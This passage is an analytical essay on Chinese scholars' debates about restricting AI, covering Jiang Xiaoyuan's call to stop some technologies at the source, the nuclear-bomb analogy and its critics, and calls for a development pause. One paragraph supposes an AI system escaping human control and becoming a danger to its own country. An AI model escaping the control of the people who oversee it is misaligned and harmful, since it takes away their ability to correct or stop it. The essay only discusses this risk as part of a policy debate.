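Scientists clearly had shared norms, which worked quickly once everyone knew what He Jiankui had done, but didn't prevent the births of the gene-edited babies. That may be tolerable for gene editing, where one violation affects a few people, though it may be terrible for them. If Jiang is right about AI, one violation could be enough to threaten humanity. He Jiankui announced what he had done, and he had colleagues who gained nothing from it, whereas a company that crosses a limit on AI may gain a great deal by keeping quiet.

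Wang is pessimistic about companies for this reason. Google decided to leave Project Maven, an American military project, after its staff protested, but Amazon and Microsoft went on seeking or signing government contracts. Wang also blames a belief among scientists that research has no forbidden zones. Joseph Redmon, who created a widely used image-recognition system, gave up the field because of its uses in warfare and surveillance. Another researcher, Kevin Zakka, replied that the possibility of harm was no reason for scientists to stop work, and that they should use their influence to raise the alarm. Wang expects most researchers to side with Zakka.

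### Jiang's concession

In the exchange that tested Jiang most, Yu said that a technology that ended in human extinction would violate the highest principle, existence. Lin replied that it might not end that way, because there was a 50% chance that we would destroy the machines and a 50% chance that they would destroy us. He may not have meant the number seriously, but Jiang took it at face value and asked why, in that case, anyone should develop them. Jiang called technology a double-edged sword whose harmful edge was growing, and said people would have to stop some technologies at the source.

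Lin answered that scientists in America and Britain would speed up even if China stopped. He said a country that halts its science ends up backward and beaten, as China was a century ago.

Jiang agreed. "If we don't do it, others will," he said (in translation). He gave the example of Einstein, who urged Roosevelt to act because Nazi Germany was studying the atomic bomb, but late in life signed a declaration against nuclear weapons. In Jiang's reading, Einstein had come to see that the bomb was evil in itself and that he had acted because he had no choice. In a new book, *What Should We Let Science Do Today?* (今天让科学做什么), Jiang had divided science and technology into four classes. At the forum he named two of them, controversial work that people don't need to do and controversial work that they now cannot avoid, and he put AI in the second. He said the Americans were keenest on military AI,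 so if China developed it too, it should do so in the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave Mao's China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite.

Jiang has spent years calling AI one of the two most dangerous things people are doing. By classing it as work that China can't avoid, he gives up most of what restriction at the source would achieve. He is left opposing only the AI that nobody needs for national security, which is hard to separate out because the same chips and programs serve civilian and military purposes. Strictly speaking, he doesn't contradict himself. He had said that people must stop *some* technologies at the source, and he can hold that AI isn't yet one of them because no country can stop it alone. He can also regret AI development and still think it necessary.

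His own example also weakens his argument. Einstein's regret came after the bomb had been built, too late to prevent it. If AI is a growing tiger, accepting its development as "unavoidable for now" means choosing to raise it during the only period when stopping is easy. The German project that frightened Einstein also never came close to producing a bomb. Governments in a race often overestimate their rivals and act on those estimates.

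Neither man raised a deeper problem with the argument from the race, which is that it works only for weapons that obey their owners. A country with its own atomic bombs can deter an enemy that has them. But if the danger is that AI escapes human control, a Chinese system that escapes would not protect China from an American one, and would be a second danger. Jiang could reply that military AI is useful well before it becomes uncontrollable, so a country can race for a while and then stop, but he had always maintained that people wouldn't recognise when to stop.

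Jiang could still argue for an agreement between countries to stop together. Some evidence supports Lin's side that such an agreement is hard to reach. Wang recounts that about 2,400 researchers from more than 90 countries signed a declaration against lethal autonomous weapons in July 2018, and that two months later the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on a ban. In 2023 Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues found governments and scholars divided between borrowing from arms control, banning such weapons outright and setting technical norms, and expected none of these approaches to prevail soon. An agreement may still be possible, but Jiang would need it sooner than Zhu's group expects.

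### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), who teach international affairs at Jiang's university, attack such comparisons in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting Past the Nuclear Analogy Trap"), though they don't name him. Their targets include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants controls on AI like those on nuclear technology, and Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who looked to nuclear arms control for a way to prevent an AI arms race.

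Su and Jia argue that AI spreads differently from nuclear technology. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium and large plants that inspectors can watch, whereas AI is built from algorithms, data and computing power, much of it shared openly. They liken AI to solar power. They also think the risks differ in kind, because nuclear regulators know what the danger is, even if they may not know who poses it, while neither regulators nor developers of AI know what the danger will be or where it will appear.

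This barely weakens Jiang's comparison, because he wasn't proposing a system of inspections. He used the bomb to describe people building something they think evil because they fear that others will build it first. The argument about spreading is a stronger objection to restriction at the source. If AI has no equivalent of a uranium mine, it isn't obvious where the source is. Su and Jia may overstate this for the most powerful systems. They acknowledge that large language models made computing power a scarce resource, and governments can count scarce chips. But counting chips doesn't let governments withdraw a finished model after its developer has published it.

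Their point about shared ignorance could support either side. They conclude that people should learn to live with uncertainty and that comparing AI to the atomic bomb spreads needless fear. Jiang would surely say that not knowing what AI will become is a reason to hold it back.

The criticism of Jiang that does hold concerns his Cold War comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little and fought for supremacy, while China and the United States depend on each other economically and can both gain from AI. Su and Jia fear that nuclear language persuades each country that it must win, and so helps to produce the arms race it describes. The phrase "two bombs, one satellite" is a source of pride in China and recalls a poor country catching up under threat, so invoking it encourages the military AI that Jiang wants less of.

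### Other Chinese calls for restraint

Less than two weeks before the debate, the investor Kai-Fu Lee warned in the *New York Times* that AI would unbalance economies and shift power between countries. Zhu Yehua's survey includes both this warning and the earlier view of Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University, who thought strong AI was still very far off. Jiang was unusual among them in wanting to stop some technology altogether.

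After ChatGPT's release, scientists who build AI called for restraint. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He told *Wenhui Bao* that companies were rushing to build large models while few people discussed how to guard against the risks. He thought six months would not be enough but was better than no preparation. Zeng was making Jiang's tiger argument, but for a temporary pause. He also held that existing AI was an information-processing tool with no real understanding, so his case for slowing down did not depend on believing that superintelligence was coming.

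Huang Tiejun also signed the letter, but later preferred to strengthen defences. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports him as saying that nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp, and that people should build stronger shields. In 2015, the year of Jiang's newspaper interview, Huang had hoped that humans would merge into the evolution of a "superbrain", which is close to what Jiang called gentle elimination. By June 2026 he considered self-improving AI feasible but not controllable, and still opposed dwelling on the danger. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. Neither approach would hold AI back at the source. Both are sensible if defence can keep up with AI, but Jiang's central worry is that it can't.

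Chen Yun (陈, 2025), in *AI 时代的数智治理* ("Digital Governance in the Age of AI"), shares Jiang's concern about jobs and about what machines do to people's humanity, but rejects both doomsday and utopian stories.

Wang Yanyu's position is the closest to Jiang's. He draws on Liu Yidong, who in 1999 proposed the idea of "destruction-causing knowledge", meaning knowledge that is dangerous for people to have at all. If such knowledge exists, punishing misuse comes too late, and intervention has to come at the research stage. Wang therefore asks governments to put certain areas of AI research off limits and to enforce this by withdrawing funds, imposing fines or prosecuting. Jiang's call at the forum included no means of enforcement. Wang's measures would still work only in countries willing to use them, so he, like Jiang, leaves Lin's question about the other countries unanswered.
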